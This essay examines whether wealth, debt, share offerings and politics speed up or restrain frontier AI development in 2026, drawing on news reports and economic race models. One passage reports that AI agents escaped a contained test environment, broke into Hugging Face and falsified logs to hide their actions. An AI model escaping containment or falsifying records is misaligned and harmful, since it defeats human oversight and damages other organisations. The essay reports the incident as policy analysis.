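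Companies openly raise money to develop AI faster. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI raised $20 billion to accelerate its infrastructure and AI development. So there is good evidence that wealth speeds up development, but it is harder to say by how much. If every developer has more to spend and factories can't make chips any faster, some of the money will only push up the price of chips.

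Cheap capital can also let companies be more cautious. A company with plenty of cash can delay a release for six weeks and still make payroll, while one that is nearly out of money may have to sell whatever product it has. This is the best argument that richer companies could be safer, but it holds only if they choose to use the money that way. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, cheaper computing power can either increase or reduce risk.

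### Debt, leases and the need for revenue

A company that has borrowed to build data centres has to repay its lenders whether or not its next model is safe. Bloomberg calculated in late October that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including leases of up to 30 years. In November 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing power over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue was then running at about $20 billion a year.

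Companies badly need revenue to meet these commitments, but they don't have to build more dangerous models to earn it. A company can stop training a new model and use the same chips to serve more customers with an existing one. Debt therefore pushes companies towards wide deployment more directly than towards faster research.

Competition may turn debt into a reason for AI companies to keep racing. If customers move to whichever model is best, a company that stops improving its models will lose the revenue it needs to pay its rent. A monopolist with the same debts could wait. This is plausible, but there is no well-documented case of a company releasing a dangerous model early to make a debt payment, so the effect of debt on safety is still conjecture.

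### Selling shares to the public

A company that offers shares to the public has to persuade investors that it will grow. Anthropic has been preparing to go public while its chief executive asks the industry to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company has boasted of a possible market worth $30 trillion a year, about a quarter of the world's output. According to Basu, its leaked prospectus included both a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning to investors that the company's technology could pose existential risks.

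Karpf believes Amodei's moral concerns must conflict with his self-interest. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observes that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay the share offering.

Altman delayed OpenAI's public offering. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* quotes him as calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything happening with safety. He evidently thought that public shareholders would make careful decisions harder, although OpenAI's large losses were another reason to wait. The company could wait because private investors were willing to keep funding it. Here greater wealth relieved some of the pressure to please the stock market, but the same investors were also paying for more computing power.

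Nobody yet knows how much a share offering changes a developer's behaviour. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh the public interest against profit, but shareholders who dislike a delay can still sell their shares. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* asks how investors eager for profits would react to a slower pace. Their reaction would also affect employees, many of whom own shares.

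### Do savers give governments a reason to hold back?

Many people who have never bought an AI company's shares own some through a pension or an index fund. If AI companies made up a third of a fund and a slowdown cut their value by 30 percent, the fund would fall by 10 percent. Someone with $100,000 in it would lose $10,000. A government might hesitate to slow the industry if millions of voters stood to lose that much.

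Politicians' concern about the stock market is the most speculative of the financial incentives. American leaders' objections in September were mainly about China. In two television interviews described in *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026), Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium. He warned about China and said that the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe. The politicians' statements provide no evidence that they were worried about the stock market, though they may have been without mentioning it.

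Voters with savings don't seem to have protected the industry either. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash in the November midterm elections. The Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate.

Wiblin still expects a strong AI law to be difficult to pass. Wiblin thinks a bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but President Trump could veto it. Overriding the veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. So even a strong and widespread public wish for caution may not influence the people who decide how fast companies build AI.

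### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter said that society might need extra time to deal with new risks, but that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

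The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. As thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out, they asked for a way to coordinate later and did not call for an immediate slowdown. A company could therefore support the letter with little sacrifice, since it could keep training its next model.

The government had already held up some models by then. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it. Officials acted because of what the models could do. These cases show that even a government trying to win the race will sometimes stop a rich company from releasing a model, at least when it sees a threat to national security. But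 the government was restricting access to finished models, not how quickly companies could build new ones.

The danger became easier to see over the summer, when AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a contained environment during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and code. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* says that nearly 700 agents took part and that they falsified logs to hide what they had done.

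Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its work on advanced models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. Yet in early September, around when the article appeared, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a large step towards AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. Basu adds that, according to The New York Times, OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's agents started breaking into other organisations' computers.

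### Amodei's call for a slower pace

On September 12, Amodei asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* sets out his three steps:

1. Every leading developer gives outside evaluators the same access as employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, with an exemption from the competition laws that might forbid this.
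3. The United States seeks agreements with China, which could range from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean stopping, and that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him within a day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes their new position as putting safety before growth, even at a cost. They gave few details. Altman promised to give evaluators similar access, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct but the details needed work. As Outlook India cautions, neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan.

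Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI development. When people proposed a slowdown in 2023, he did not think it made much sense because models were too weak to act coherently on their own, deceive people effectively or carry out serious cyberattacks. By 2026 they could do far more, and developers had much more evidence of how they failed. By then, he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could substantially reduce the risk.

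He gave two specific reasons for his new caution, and both concern the danger of AI: its growing ability to improve itself and the breach at Hugging Face. He did not mention that Anthropic had become several hundred times more valuable since early 2023, but that omission proves little because it would be an odd thing to mention.

Critics saw self-interest in the plan. The American Conservative argued that strict rules would create a cartel, because new companies could not afford to follow them. This is a fair worry, but it doesn't show that the rules would fail to reduce risk. A market with fewer competitors might even be safer, as it is in several of the race models. The New Indian Express objected that nobody outside a data centre can tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. That makes a limit on speed harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which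 satellites can count.

### Six weeks of restraint

Amodei opens *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) by arguing that developers and governments can change the odds of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. This is a reasonable objection to models such as Jones's stopping rule, in which the planner chooses only when to stop.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises the laws that Anthropic's CEO proposed. Companies would have to assess the risks before they trained or used an advanced model, meet safety thresholds before going further, and give independent evaluators access. The government could block unsafe models. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

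Anthropic had already done some of this on its own. It had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and Parekh reports that it already applied a 14-day version of the waiting period internally. These delays are better evidence of caution than an essay, because the company gave up time that its rivals could use.

However, the likely effect on risk is small. In Gan's model, when laboratories race at full speed, each month of shared delay lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083. If all three arrived six weeks later, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 72 percent, and it would fall less if only one laboratory delayed.

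Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI liked the essay but thought people should judge Anthropic by what it did. The only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an October draft that would have overridden some state AI laws and stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. Bullock predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws. If Anthropic backs a bill that contains Amodei's proposals, that will be evidence against Bullock's prediction.

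Others thought the proposals were too weak. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said that nothing in them would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warned that regulators don't know how to tell which models are dangerous, so companies might continue as before, but with official approval.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration preferred to let the companies regulate themselves. On September 29, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Hindustan Times lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The one-page agreement asks each company for four layers of protection:

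- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board that oversees the results

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Amodei called it only a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Their companies planned more than half of the $740 billion in capital spending for 2026.

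Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. It sets no limit on how much computing power a laboratory can put into making AI more capable, so each laboratory still gains as much as before from speeding up. Even if the accord's four layers became law, companies would still decide how fast to develop AI.

Better safety work could lead the laboratories to go faster. Suppose the audits make safety research 25 percent more productive. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories kept to their old speed. But because development is now safer, they raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 percent. This offsets about a quarter of the improvement, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Gan does not estimate how well real audits would work, so the accord could reduce risk by more or less than this.

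The audits could also help companies notice when a rival speeds up, a benefit that Gan's model leaves out. In Fudenberg and Koh's work, companies can hold back together if they notice this quickly. An auditor could provide that information by reporting on training as well as safety. But the accord does not require companies to publish the results, so rivals might never see them.

### Trump, Xi and the fear of losing a lead

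Trump rejected a slowdown several times in September. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." The New Indian Express reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said nothing else would matter if China took the lead. In race models, this belief corresponds to a prize that leaves the loser with almost nothing. The belief also makes a joint pause harder to sustain, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

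Trump also denied that the danger was serious. In *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he compared warnings about AI to other alleged hoaxes, including climate change. If he believes this, we can learn little from his refusal about how wealth affects the value of safety, because even a very rich and careful person won't pay to avoid a risk they think is imaginary.

At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he put the American lead at one to two years and did not want to share technology with a country that was behind. In most race models, a larger lead should make caution easier, but Trump treated the lead as something to protect, and a leader who values it for its own sake will not give up any of it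 for safety, whether rich or poor.

The US and China still agreed to cooperate a little, setting up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), they also planned to share methods for testing AI. On November 10, Bessent said that the countries would keep competing but should work together to avoid misunderstandings.

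A week later, it was still unclear how the warnings would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would run the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, said that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the governments would then have to agree on which ones were bad enough to mention.

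A hotline can make a crisis less dangerous without slowing the race, much as coded locks on nuclear weapons reduced the chance of an unauthorised launch without reducing the number of warheads. Both sides can accept a hotline because neither has to give up any capability.

Chinese leaders expressed more support for AI safety. At the White House, Xi said that the United States and China had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control (DNA India, *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that might hold back innovation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

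China was the one asking for safety, even though output per person is about six times higher in the United States, so national income does not seem to determine caution. But a country that is behind gives up little by talking about cooperation. A joint slowdown could give China time to catch up, and neither Xi's remarks nor the September agreements set any limit on Chinese development. China also objected to Amodei's version of a slowdown, which includes tighter controls on selling chips to China. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, as calling his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

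The different positions therefore have at least two explanations. Xi may be more worried about AI than Trump is, or China may have more to gain from slowing its rival. China's conduct would be better evidence than its speeches. For example, a Chinese laboratory might delay a model for safety reasons when it could have taken the lead, or the government might offer to let foreign inspectors into its data centres in return for the same access abroad.

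### Did wealth or danger change the companies' behaviour?

Each explanation of the race predicts what companies and governments will do as they get richer. The table compares these predictions with events in 2026.

| Explanation | Prediction | Events that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Richer decision-makers want more safety | The richest developers slow down, even alone | Anthropic delayed training by at least six weeks |
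| Rivalry prevents restraint | Developers ask for joint limits but do little alone | Rival executives backed a slowdown while releasing new models |
| Wealth pays for speed | Spending rises with companies' resources | The four largest spenders planned about 80 percent more than in 2025 |
| People respond to danger | Calls for caution follow new evidence of harm | OpenAI paused some work after the Hugging Face breach |

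Each explanation has something in its favour, and they can all be true at once. A company can have enough money to slow down and a new reason to be afraid, but still hurry because of a rival.

The timing of the industry's calls for restraint points more to danger than to wealth as the cause. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) traces the calls from a statement by Anthropic in June to Amodei's essay in September. The calls multiplied within a few months, as AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers and researchers resigned in protest, whereas the companies had been getting richer for years. But the companies' valuations were also rising quickly in 2026, so timing alone can't rule out wealth as a cause.

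Anthropic's earlier conduct is harder to reconcile with a strong wealth effect. In 2023, when investors valued it at about $4 billion, the company promised not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped the promise in February 2026, when it was worth about $380 billion, almost a hundred times as much. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained the decision to Time by saying that a one-sided commitment made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

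Some of that change may have come from learning more about the technology. A company can also make a promise more easily when it is years away from having to keep it. Still, if wealth strongly increased caution, it should have made the promise easier to keep.

Musk is a similar example. In March 2023, when he was already one of the richest people in the world, he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for at least six months. He announced xAI that July. His fortune did not stop him from wanting a pause, but it allowed him to start another competitor when the pause didn't happen.

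A sharp fall in AI share prices, with no change in the technology, would be a better test of how wealth affects AI companies. If they became more willing to take risks, that would suggest wealth had been making them careful. If they cut their spending on chips and slowed down, that would suggest wealth had mainly helped them move faster. The test would be imperfect, because a crash would also reduce the rewards companies expect from AI and make it harder to pay for data centres already under construction.
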